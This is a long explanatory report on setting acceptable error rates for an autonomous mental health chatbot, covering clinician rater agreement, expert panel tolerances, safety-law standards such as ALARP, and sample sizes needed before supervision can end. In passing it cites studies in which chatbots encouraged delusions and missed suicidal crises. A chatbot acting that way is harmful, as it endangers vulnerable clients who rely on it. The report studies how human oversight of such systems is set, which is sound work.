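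*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) found similarly low agreement among raters on diabetes counselling, with an ICC of 0.272 for overall quality, compared with the psychiatrists' combined figure of 0.269. Averaging three raters' scores increased the ICC to about 0.53 in both studies. But if two psychiatrists who disagree about the limits of AI give scores of 2 and 4, the average of 3 represents neither view.

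Clinicians agree more when they look for specific behaviours. When 15 clinicians tried an early version of VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, they gave matching ratings only 36–48% of the time, depending on the topic (*VERA-MH Concept Paper*, 2025). Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested a later version on 90 simulated conversations (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, 2026). Six trained clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* reports agreement of 0.775 on a similar scale for a checklist of five behaviours.

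Even so, the most common disagreement in the VERA-MH study was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the two ends of the scale. It accounted for 27.5% of disagreements, or nearly 5% of all pairs of ratings. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so outside clinicians might agree less.

A detailed form can also settle a disputed question before rating begins. The VERA-MH form classifies a failure to mention being an AI as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". The strict psychiatrist in the other study would presumably object, but would have to apply that classification when using this form. A service that wants consistent counts needs such a form, and the panel that sets the limits should write or at least approve it.

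### What agreement statistics miss

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. This range isn't comparable to an ICC of 0.27, because raw agreement includes agreement by chance. The table lists the statistics a panel is most likely to encounter.

| Statistic | What it measures | What it can miss |
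|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often raters give the same answer | Chance: two reviewers who each approve 95% of replies at random will agree 90.5% of the time |
| Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha | Agreement beyond chance | Frequent agreement, if nearly all the answers are the same |
| ICC | The share of variation due to real differences between items | Close agreement on items that hardly differ |
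| Content validity index | The share of the panel that considers an item relevant | Members who dropped out, and the dissenters' reasons |
| Coefficient of variation | The standard deviation divided by the mean | Whether the spread comes from one extreme answer or a divided panel |

Schmidgall and colleagues' study shows how raw agreement can differ from kappa. Psychiatrists and an automated grader compared 60 pairs of interviews, each with one by the trained agent and one by the untrained model. They preferred the same interview in 68.3% of pairs. But both favored the trained agent so often that chance alone would have produced 72.2% agreement, which made kappa slightly negative (−0.14).

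Delphi panels often use simpler criteria. *A Chinese Expert Consensus on the Artificial Intelligence Proficiency of Medical Students* accepted an item if it averaged at least 4 out of 5 and its coefficient of variation was below 0.25. This works for importance scores but not for tolerances, which can easily differ between experts by a factor of 100. Publishing every expert's figure and the ratio of the highest to the lowest is more informative for tolerances.

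Raters can also agree closely and still be wrong. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, a paper on mouth ulcer advice, reports a kappa of 0.855 for safety but warns that consistent ratings may not measure the right thing. If no one on a panel has worked on a crisis line, they may all miss the same danger.

### Five experts and three severity classes

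In this invented example, five experts set limits on failures by the chatbot whose replies clinicians approve. A critical failure is missing a sign that a client is in immediate danger, a serious failure is discouraging a client from seeking treatment, and a minor failure is a clumsy or repetitive reply. The figures are the maximum number of conversations per 10,000 in which each expert would accept each type of failure. The last row gives the failures clinicians found in 20,000 supervised conversations, also expressed per 10,000.

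| | Critical | Serious | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | 1 | 20 | 300 |
| Psychologist | 5 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Crisis counsellor | 1 | 10 | 500 |
| Former service user | 2 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Operations manager | 10 | 100 | 2,000 |
| **Median** | 2 | 20 | 1,000 |
| **Strictest value** | 1 | 5 | 300 |
| **Median with one veto** | 2 | 5 | 1,000 |
| **Agent's record** | 1.5 | 12 | 600 |

If the median sets the limits, the agent passes in every class. If the strictest value does, it fails in every class.

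The median is hard to manipulate. If the operations manager raised their answer from 10 to 1,000, the median would stay the same, while the mean would rise from 3.8 to about 202. But a panel that uses the median also ignores a member who has noticed a danger the others missed. Using the strictest value takes that member's concern into account, but it lets any one person block the agent, and the limit can only get stricter as the panel grows.

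The veto rule is a compromise that lets each member reject the median in one class by giving a written reason. The limit for that class then drops to the member's own figure. Only the former service user uses the veto, for serious failures, explaining that a discouraging reply once delayed their own treatment by a year. The agent now exceeds the limit only in that class, so its developers know what to fix.

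The limits also depend on who votes. If the operations manager advises but doesn't vote, the medians fall to 1.5, 15 and 750. The agent still passes, but its three conversations with critical failures put it exactly at the limit, and a fourth would have reversed the decision.

Some experts will say that the acceptable rate of critical failures is zero. No record, however long, can prove a rate of zero, so the coordinator should ask what they mean. If they mean that the agent should never handle such conversations alone, the panel should record that as an objection to autonomy.

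### Convenient figures and professional interests

The tolerances in the example are all round numbers, and real ones usually would be too. People reach for 1% or 5% because they are familiar, and once someone has mentioned a number, others tend to stay near it. That is one reason to ask each expert privately first. To check for this effect, the coordinator can also suggest a starting point of 1 in 100 to half the panel and 1 in 100,000 to the other half. If the two halves give answers that are far apart, those answers depend more on the suggestion than on judgement.

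Experts are less likely to answer by habit when asked about an expected number of clients instead of a rate. An expert who is comfortable with 2 critical failures per 10,000 conversations may object on learning that, in a service with 100,000 conversations a year, the agent would miss 20 people in danger annually.

The other suspicion is that experts set strict limits to protect their profession. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, polled staff in a Danish radiology department that had begun using AI to assess knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. On average, the 44 people in the analysis would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from human readers but only 6.8% from the AI. In earlier research, humans had made errors in 10–14% of such cases and this AI in 13%. The staff's limit would therefore have excluded the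 AI even though it performed about as well as people.

Lenskjold and colleagues mention fear of replacement as one possible explanation, but the poll can't separate it from other explanations. The AI's misclassification of its first patient prompted the poll. Secretaries and administrators also voted, and everyone answered the question about humans first. The answers also varied widely, and the standard deviation for AI, 8.8 points, was larger than the average.

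Some experts would hold AI to a standard that almost no clinician could meet. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of the Australian dermatologists surveyed said that an AI's error rate must match that of the best dermatologist.

People with no job at stake can be just as strict, however. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI. Two of them gave the good reason that an AI's errors may be systematic. A chatbot that misunderstands a certain way of hinting at suicide may misunderstand every client who uses it, whereas different clinicians make different mistakes. A panel should take that argument seriously even from a psychiatrist who worries about being replaced.

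Several remedies follow:

- Ask each member for a tolerable rate for a human colleague as well as for the agent, in random order, and ask for the reason behind any difference.
- After the first round, show the panel how often clinicians actually make the same errors. *Paper to Pixels* cites a framework that includes human performance among the factors for setting a minimum accuracy, along with how critical the task is and how much error clinical practice accepts. Showing these figures earlier would create another anchor.
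- Calculate the limits again without the members who would gain from autonomy, and then without those who would lose from it. If either result changes the decision, publish both.

Some disagreement will remain. Jafari and colleagues recommend treating it as a signal that a case needs human oversight, and a service can apply the same idea when it sets its limits. For example, if the panel's tolerances for a failure still differ by more than a factor of 10, the service might keep supervising any conversation in which that failure could occur. In the invented example, the tolerances for serious failures range from 5 to 100, a factor of 20, so clinicians would still have to approve replies whenever a client asks about treatment.

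## What justifies calling a rate acceptable

By the median rule, the five experts in the last example would tolerate 2 critical failures per 10,000 conversations. A service then knows what the experts would accept, but not whether they have good reasons. In *AI for mental health*, a study of clinicians' expectations, respondents emphasised 80% accuracy as the threshold for trusting an AI tool. The researchers attributed the figure to intuition and noted that 44.4% of respondents had no formal training in AI.

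The EU's AI Act leaves the same gap. It requires providers of high-risk systems to judge that the risk remaining after all precautions is acceptable, but van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Acceptable Misalignment* that it doesn't fully settle the principles for that judgement. They propose three conditions for accepting the risk from robots that keep learning: the remaining risk is limited, someone can justify it publicly, and the judgement stays open to revision. They add that a market or a majority may accept a technology only because the people at risk lack information or alternatives.

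People defend a rate on six main grounds, all of which concern harm. A service therefore has to convert its intervention rate into a harm rate before it can use any of them.

### From interventions to harm

For one severity class, the conversion is roughly

residual harm per conversation = error rate × share of errors no longer caught × chance that an uncaught error causes harm.

The intervention rate helps only with the first term. In the running example, clinicians corrected 1.5 critical failures per 10,000 conversations. If they catch 75% of such failures, the true error rate is 1.5 / 0.75, or 2 per 10,000. Suppose that an automated check will replace the clinicians and catch 60%, leaving 40%, and that one uncaught failure in 100 leads to a death. The autonomous agent's residual harm is then

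(2 / 10,000) × 0.4 × (1 / 100) = 0.8 deaths per million conversations.

Under supervision the clinicians miss 25% of the failures, which gives 0.5 deaths per million. Replacing them with the check adds 0.3.

The same formula, run backwards, turns a tolerated harm rate into a tolerated intervention rate:

tolerable intervention rate = tolerable harm rate × reviewer sensitivity ÷ (share no longer caught × chance of harm).

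If the service tolerates 1 death per million conversations, it can tolerate about 1.9 necessary corrections of critical failures per 10,000, and the agent's rate of 1.5 is within the limit. If the clinicians catch only half of the failures instead of 75%, the limit drops to 1.25 and the agent fails, because each recorded correction then implies more missed failures. Poorer reviewing should therefore make the limit stricter. If the clinicians catch 75% but there is no automated check, the limit is 0.75.

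A limit on harm sets a maximum for overrides but a minimum for escalations, because a person still handles escalated cases after the agent becomes autonomous. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models an organisation that limits the expected harm from errors in the cases its software finishes alone. That limit determines the highest risk score at which the software may act, and a person must handle every case above it. If 4% of 10,000 weekly conversations score above the cut-off, people must handle at least 400.

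### No worse than the people now doing the work

A service that already tolerates its clinicians' errors seems to have no reason to reject an agent that makes equally few. Hank Greely, who studies the law and ethics of new medical technology, takes roughly this view in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025), a collection of expert answers that did not aim for consensus. He thinks demanding perfection from AI is a mistake, and would require its promoters to prove that care without a human in the loop is at least as good as care with one. In the same collection, the psychologist Robert Levenson adds that chatbots will miss some suicidal users, and that policymakers should compare how often chatbots and human therapists do so.

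Showing that an agent is "no worse" requires a margin, because no study can show that two rates are exactly equal. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers set in advance the largest disadvantage they will accept, and the new treatment passes only if the data rule out anything larger. If clinicians miss 2% of suicide signs and the margin is half a percentage point, the data must rule out a miss rate above 2.5% for the agent, and someone still has to justify the half point. Margins can also add up if each version of an agent is compared only with the one before. Five successive versions, each half a point worse than the last, could all pass and end at 4.5%, so every version should be compared with the original clinicians.

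A comparison with human performance can show very little if the allowed margin is too wide. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses a tender-evaluation system as an example. Pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent in 3.0% of cases, and pairs of one human and one AI in 2.8%, which supports a claim of "no worse". The paper sets an acceptance threshold of 5%. If that applies to the difference between the two rates, as the notation suggests, the human-AI pairs could have been inconsistent in 8% of cases and still passed.

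The next difficulty is choosing which human to compare the AI with. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" drivers, a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk. According to the government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Law Commissions had offered three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than average. Everyone who responded wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed. A later consultation proposed "competent and careful", which 56% supported and 39% opposed. People in government workshops could describe how such a driver behaves but tended not to express it in statistics. The government now proposes to test cars on behaviours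 such as anticipating hazards.

One study in the consultation paper compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars and human drivers, and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars. Nobody keeps a similar record of the hints of suicide that therapists miss. A clinician checks every reply from a supervised chatbot, but usually nobody reads the clinician's own conversations, so a comparison of recorded errors will favour the clinician. To correct for this, the same reviewers can read transcripts from both without knowing which is which. The physician Daniel Barron recommends comparing AI with people one task at a time, which would also help, since an agent may be better than clinicians at explaining sleep hygiene and worse at noticing danger.

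Even with good data, someone has to choose a baseline. Suppose errors lead to 1 death per million conversations with unaided clinicians, 0.8 with the autonomous agent and 0.5 with the supervised agent. The autonomous agent is then safer than the clinicians but less safe than the supervised agent. If clients now have the supervised agent, that is the fairer comparison, and the one Greely's question implies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers of the most advanced AI use inconsistent baselines, only some of them human. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that allowed them to judge their safeguards partly by competitors' practices. Under such a clause, the acceptable risk rises when the industry becomes less careful.

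### Better than the care people would otherwise get

Many people who might use a mental health agent would otherwise get no care. In low-income countries, fewer than 10% of people with psychosis receive care, according to the WHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025). Rich countries do better, but *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites a survey in which 35.5–50.3% of serious cases in high-income countries had gone untreated for a year. An agent that would be a poor substitute for a therapist might still help these people.

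A service rarely serves only people who would otherwise have no care. In a hypothetical service with 5,000 clients, 3,000 would otherwise have no care and 2,000 would see a clinician. The yearly rate of serious harm is 10 per 1,000 people without care, 6 with the agent and 4 with a clinician.

| Arrangement | Harm among the 3,000 | Harm among the 2,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 30 | 8 | 38 |
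| Agent for everyone | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Agent only for those without care | 18 | 8 | 26 |

Giving everyone the agent reduces total harm but makes 2,000 people worse off. *Your Robot Therapist Will See You Now* described this trade-off in 2019, calling AI decidedly better than no services at all but warning that it could become an excuse for replacing established ones. In *Unequal benefits, unequal harms*, Gilbert (2026) likewise warns that self-guided chatbots can put people at risk and widen inequality.

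Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist, objects to the premise. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, she argues that the shortage of therapists is partly a choice, because the money going into AI could train many more of them. She may be right about budgets, but a person on a waiting list tonight can't be treated by a therapist who hasn't started training. The justification still holds for that person as long as the service checks that its clients really have no alternative and that they do better than similar people who don't use it. Many of those people will be using a general-purpose chatbot, so "nothing" may not be the right comparison.

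### An absolute ceiling on serious harm

Both comparisons allow a high rate of harm if the alternative is bad enough. A ceiling limits harm regardless of the alternative, on the premise that everyone has a right to some level of protection, whatever others stand to gain. The best-known figures come from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for nearly all workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. People may tolerate a risk between these levels for its benefits if whoever is responsible for it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

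If clients of the invented service have 20 conversations a year each, 0.8 deaths per million conversations is an average yearly risk of 16 in a million, or 1 in 62,500. That is well under the ceiling, but under HSE's guidance, inspectors should consider the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed. If 5% of clients account for 80% of the deaths, the yearly risk for those clients is about 1 in 3,900, which is above the ceiling.

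HSE admits that ceilings tend to rest on worst cases and can lead to precautions that cost far more than they are worth. Some mental health clients have a suicide risk above 1 in 10,000 before they use an agent, so a ceiling on their total risk would deny them even an agent that lowers it. The ceiling should therefore cover only deaths that a competent clinician would probably have prevented. Those deaths are hard to estimate, and HSE derived its figures for industrial hazards and meant them as guidelines. The figures are useful for ruling an agent out, but a risk below 1 in 10,000 isn't necessarily acceptable. Most British industries were already far below the limit for workers when HSE published it.

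### As low as reasonably practicable

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the English Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. It held that an owner may omit a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. British safety law calls the resulting standard "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

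Several points in HSE's guidance would matter to a service that wants to stop reviewing replies. Owners may relax a control when circumstances change, provided that the risk remains as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They can't use a lack of money as an excuse, or assume that a practice is good enough because the whole industry follows it. HSE also won't accept a less protective option just because it is significantly cheaper.

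Suppose the service has 100,000 conversations a year, reviewing each one costs £5, and the service values preventing a death at £2 million. If clinicians and the automated check miss failures independently, using both misses 10% of failures, while the check alone misses 40%. Keeping the clinicians then prevents 0.06 deaths a year for £500,000. That is £8.3 million per death prevented, about four times the benefit, and lawyers could argue over whether that is grossly disproportionate. But suppose 5% of conversations contain two-thirds of the failures that the check misses. Reviewing only those conversations costs £25,000 a year and prevents 0.04 deaths, or £625,000 per death prevented, so the service must keep reviewing them. Reviewing the other 95% costs nearly £24 million per death prevented, so the service has a good case for stopping those reviews.

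The result depends on a price for a life and on probabilities that the service estimates itself. The test at least exposes those assumptions to challenge, and HSE demands more rigorous arguments as the risk increases, though it has no formula for how disproportionate a cost must be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes ALARP for the most advanced AI models too, where even a negligible chance of catastrophe might otherwise seem infinitely bad. It's hard to see how the test helps there, since no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. It works better for harms a service can count, and only alongside an upper limit on risk, because otherwise a huge risk could pass if reducing it were expensive enough.

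### The consent of those who bear the risk

A client who knowingly accepts the risks of an autonomous agent is in a different position from one who has them imposed. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) takes a set of questions for testing this from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Do the people exposed to a risk benefit from it? Did they decide to run it, and did they have all the relevant information? Does the decision-maker profit from exposing them? A company that drops human review to save on salaries, and tells clients only in its terms of service, does badly on these questions.

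Consent would be better if the service stated the estimated risk, offered a human at no extra cost or delay, and asked while the client was well. But someone in a crisis may be unable to weigh a risk of 1 in 62,500, and someone whose only alternative is a six-month wait isn't choosing freely. Clients also can't consent for relatives whom a failure would harm, or to a danger nobody has discovered yet. So consent can justify exposing a person to a modest, known risk, but the service still needs another reason to call the risk modest.

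### A reviewable decision by an accountable body

Informed people will still disagree about how much waiting time or money it is worth to prevent a death. One response is to base a rate's legitimacy on who sets it and how. Tech Policy Press' *We need political philosophy for mental health chatbots* proposes an independent council of users, clinicians, ethicists and others, including people from the groups most at risk. The council would oversee audits of failed escalations, report publicly, and have the power to delay a launch.

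The procedure provides a way to correct mistakes, which is van Lier and colleagues' third condition, but it isn't evidence that an agent is safe. A careful committee can still approve a bad rate, and companies can influence whom it hears from. Mistakes can be corrected only if the service can return to its earlier arrangement. *When Not to Automate* (2026) argues for cautious thresholds because an organisation can keep its staff now and automate later, but can't recover their unwritten knowledge on demand once they have gone. A council has little power to reverse its decision once the service has dismissed its clinicians, even if the rules allow it.

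### An agent that saves lives and adds a new kind of death

Suppose clinicians' errors lead to 50 deaths a year among a million clients. An autonomous agent would reduce those deaths to 25 but cause 5 others by encouraging delusions, which clinicians almost never do. Total deaths would fall to 30.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine a similar case in which road deaths halve but twice as many pedestrians die. They conclude that safety means satisfying a set of constraints, and that low total risk is only one of them. HSE has a rule of this type. For example, guards on scaffolding protect passers-by from falling objects but expose the workers who install them to falls. Because the hazard is different, the employer must separately reduce the workers' risk as far as reasonably practicable. If the new risk is still greater than the old one when both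 are properly controlled, the employer shouldn't install the guards. By analogy, saving 25 lives wouldn't excuse the service for neglecting the 5 new deaths.

Whether a rate is acceptable depends heavily on who dies. If all 5 deaths fall among 10,000 clients with a particular condition, the new failure alone gives each of them a 1 in 2,000 risk of death, five times HSE's ceiling for the public. At the average rate, clinicians' errors would have caused one death in that group every two years.

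| Ground | If anyone might be the victim | If the victims belong to a known group |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than clinicians | Permits autonomy on total deaths, but not if each kind of death has its own limit | Forbids it for the group |
| Better than the alternative | Permits it | Permits it for the group only if having no care would be worse still |
| Absolute ceiling | Permits it, at about 1 in 33,000 | Forbids it for the group |
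| ALARP | Permits it after all reasonable precautions against the new failure | Requires a clinician for the group unless the cost is grossly disproportionate |
| Consent | Permits it for clients who know about the new risk and have another option | The same, if the group knows its own risk |
| Accountable body | Permits it if the body approves and can still stop the agent | The same, if the group has a real say |

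When nobody can tell in advance who will die, the agent lowers every client's risk of death from 50 to 30 in a million. A well-informed client would then choose the agent, and denying them that choice is hard to justify. But if theClients who would die under the agent's care can be identified in advance, using it for them would sacrifice their lives for other people's safety. The service should give those clients a clinician and let the agent serve everyone else.

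Even in the first case, the estimate of 5 deaths is uncertain because this kind of failure has almost no history. Every conversation runs on the same model, so a bad update could cause 500 deaths instead of 5. HSE gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, and a service could reasonably do the same by requiring a larger advantage than 50 to 30.

### Tasks that should never be autonomous

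Some people would reject this agent even if it caused no deaths. An objection that holds at any error rate must rest on something that fewer errors wouldn't change. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman writes in the American Academy collection that a human must always be in the loop. Two of his reasons are that AI has not yet been shown to assess itself without bias and that no study of real outcomes has shown it to be safe and effective. Better evidence could remove both. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the first trial of a fully generative therapy chatbot, also says a human must be in the loop, but explicitly only for now.

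Accountability is a good reason to name a responsible person and make the company liable, but a weak reason to ban autonomous operation permanently. A therapist who harms a client can explain, apologise and lose a licence. Software can't answer for harm, but the people who decided to deploy it can. Greely would keep humans as the ultimate decision-makers on whether and how to use AI, without having one take part in each use. Requiring a human in every case can weaken accountability. A clinician who approves hundreds of drafts a day may become what Koopman and Widen, borrowing a term, call a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they couldn't really control.

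The argument from dignity is that a suffering person deserves another person's attention, and that handing them to a machine treats them as a case to process. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren (2026), in *Is Automated Therapy Dignified?*, find that automation can support or undermine dignity. They separate three strands of it: living up to one's own standards, keeping the respect of one's community, and receiving the treatment one's status calls for. Telling a stranger about an addiction can violate the first, and some people may find it less demeaning to tell a machine. That benefit depends on confidentiality, and Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren cite a study in which 44% of 578 mental health apps shared personal health information with third parties. Dignity therefore gives some clients a reason to refuse an agent and others a reason to prefer one, which supports offering a choice.

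The objection that therapy needs human contact is harder to answer. Turkle argues that healing comes from being heard by someone who has also known fear and loss, and that talking to a program is "one-on-none". *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025) found in its tests that chatbots encouraged delusions and missed crises. Newer models may do this less often, but the paper also argues that a therapeutic relationship requires an identity and a stake in the outcome, which language models lack. *How digital medicine redefines the landscape of care* holds that machines can simulate some conditions of care but can't care. *The Ethics of Humanlikeness in AI Therapy Chatbots* treats the simulation itself as a risk, because it resembles a relationship whose ethical requirements the chatbot can't fulfil.

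Alison Darcy, who founded the chatbot company Woebot, replies that the relationship in therapy is only one of several means to psychological change. Researchers can measure whether clients feel understood by a chatbot and whether they then get better. Turkle would say that such measures leave out part of therapy's purpose, because therapists try to build a capacity for relationships and not just make people feel less lonely. A long trial could address part of this dispute by testing whether clients of chatbots become better or worse at relating to other people. But if contact with a person is part of therapy itself, and not just a way of getting results, no trial or intervention rate can settle the dispute.

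Even then, the objection applies only to some tasks. It has little force against an agent that books appointments, and someone who finds it decisive for psychotherapy, as a few legislatures have, could still let an agent renew a routine prescription. It also doesn't settle what to offer people who can't get a therapist. Turkle would train more therapists, and a service could agree but still let an agent talk to people until those therapists are available, provided it doesn't call the conversations therapy.

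## How many supervised cases are needed

In the running example, the agent met the panel's limit of 2 critical failures per 10,000 conversations because clinicians found only 3 in 20,000. But a count that low could easily be luck. An agent with a true rate of 3 critical failures per 10,000 conversations, well over the limit, would show 3 or fewer in 20,000 about 15% of the time.

### From an observed rate to an upper bound

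The usual way to allow for luck is the binomial model. It treats every case as an independent draw with the same chance p of failure, so the probability of exactly k failures in n cases is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cases fail. Here p is the true rate, the one the agent would settle at over an unlimited number of similar cases, and k/n is the observed rate.

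The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is the highest true rate at which a record at least this good would occur 5% of the time. A service that treats the bound as a ceiling on the true rate will be wrong for at most one agent in 20. For 3 failures in 20,000 conversations, the bound is 3.9 per 10,000, almost double the panel's limit, so the record doesn't show that the agent is acceptable, although it may be.

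*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI method for approving business agents, therefore requires the confidence bound itself to meet the target. If it doesn't, the result is either that the agent has not qualified or that the evidence is insufficient. *AgentAssay* (2026) also has an "inconclusive" verdict. In its example, the required success rate is 85%, but the lower bound after 50 trials is only 78.9%. For the mental health service, an inconclusive verdict should mean that supervision continues.

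If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound of p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, so 300 clean cases rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. The bound covers only failures that someone would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long.

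### 98% over 250 cases, then 99% over 1,000

A rule that requires more than 98% agreement over 250 cases allows at most 4 disagreements, because 5 would be exactly 2%. More than 99% over 1,000 cases allows at most 9. The Utah Department of Commerce gives these figures for a trial of AI prescription renewals. An agent that barely passes the 250-case test has an observed disagreement rate of 1.6%, but the upper bound on its true rate is about 3.6%. For the 1,000-case test, the figures are 0.9% and about 1.6%.

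The binomial model also gives the chance that an agent with a known true rate would pass.

| True disagreement rate | Passes 250 cases (at most 4) | Passes 1,000 cases (at most 9) | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 1.5% | 68% | 7% | 5% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 13% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The first test can pass agents that exceed the 2% limit and fail agents that meet it. An agent that disagrees with clinicians in 3% of cases passes about 13% of the time, while one that disagrees in 1% fails about 11% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 5% would pass only about 0.5% of the time. The test is therefore a reasonable screen before a longer one, but passing it is weak evidence that the true rate is below 2%.

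To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, the service would have to allow at most 1 disagreement in 250 cases. An agent with a true rate of 1% would then fail 71% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% means allowing at most 4 disagreements in 1,000 cases, and an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would fail 56% of the time. Allowing more disagreements would fail fewer acceptable agents but pass more unacceptable ones, so reducing both errors takes more cases.

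### Cases needed for different limits

The first three columns of figures give the fewest supervised cases that put the 95% upper bound at or below the limit. The last column gives the number of cases in a test that an agent would pass about 80% of the time if its true rate were half the limit. Figures above 1,000 are rounded.

| Limit | No failures | 1 failure | 3 failures | 80% chance of passing at half the limit |
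|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 153 | 360 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 386 | 970 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 | 1,940 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 7,750 | 19,400 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 15,000 | 23,700 | 38,800 | 97,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 77,500 | 194,000 |

The last column is the best one for planning, because even a good agent will usually have some failures. With more cases, the agent can also pass with an observed failure rate closer to the limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests the software controlling a simulated robot, calculates how many runs are needed to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. It takes 45 runs with no failures, 306 with 10 or 1,202 with 50. Fifty failures in 1,202 runs is a rate of 4.2%, which would be too high to pass a short test.

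The number of cases needed depends mostly on how far the agent's true rate is below the limit. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* proves that the number of expert reviews grows with the inverse square of this margin, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of reviews. If the chatbot's true rate of critical failures were 1 per 10,000, it would need about 97,000 conversations for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below the limit of 2 per 10,000. If the true rate were 1.5 per 10,000, as its record suggests, it would need about 450,000, which would take four and a half years at 100,000 conversations a year. The paper also proves that running the AI more often cannot replace the expert reviews, because extra outputs don't reveal which ones an expert would reject. Improving the agent may therefore take less work than testing it for longer.

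### Failures too rare to wait for

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases has only about a 12% chance of appearing in the 1,250 cases of the two tests combined. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. At 100,000 conversations a year and £5 per review, that means nearly four months of supervision and £150,000. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 cases. For much rarer failures, the number of cases needed becomes impractical. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure.

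Drug regulators face the same problem. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller that planned for 1,250 patients, the number it could recruit in two years. If none of them had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 cases were expected in such a population, so the study added a comparison group of similar size. A mental health service that counts harms instead of errors also needs a comparison group, because some clients will attempt suicide however well the agent behaves.

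*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule of three also applies within subgroups. If only 50 of the 1,250 cases involve clients with psychosis, finding no failures in those 50 rules out only failure rates above about 6% for that group.

A service could need fewer cases if it already had good evidence about the agent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using Bayesian statistics to combine a prior estimate with the new data. If the earlier evidence is worth 500 clean cases, then after 250 more the service can be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 0.4%, compared with 1.2% from the new cases alone. The paper argues that being candid about all the available information is better than being conservative. That is sensible if the only question is what to believe. But when the developer supplies the earlier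 evidence and wants the approval, two-thirds of the evidence for the agent would be the developer's own estimate. Publishing the result both with and without the prior would at least show how much it depends on that estimate.

### What can replace waiting

Simulated crises save the most time. Suppose, as before, that one conversation in 50 contains signs of suicide risk. In 15,000 ordinary conversations, the agent would meet about 300 such clients. A service could instead simulate 300 clients at risk. If the agent missed none of them, its miss rate would be below 1%, and its rate across all conversations below

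(1 / 50) × (1 / 100) = 2 per 10,000,

which is the panel's limit.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) both describe this kind of reweighting, in which testers try difficult cases more often than they occur and then scale the results back to real frequencies. The calculation assumes a share of one in 50, and if the real share is one in 20, the bound rises to 5 per 10,000. The calculation also leaves out critical failures in the other 98% of conversations, where a client may show no recognised sign of risk.

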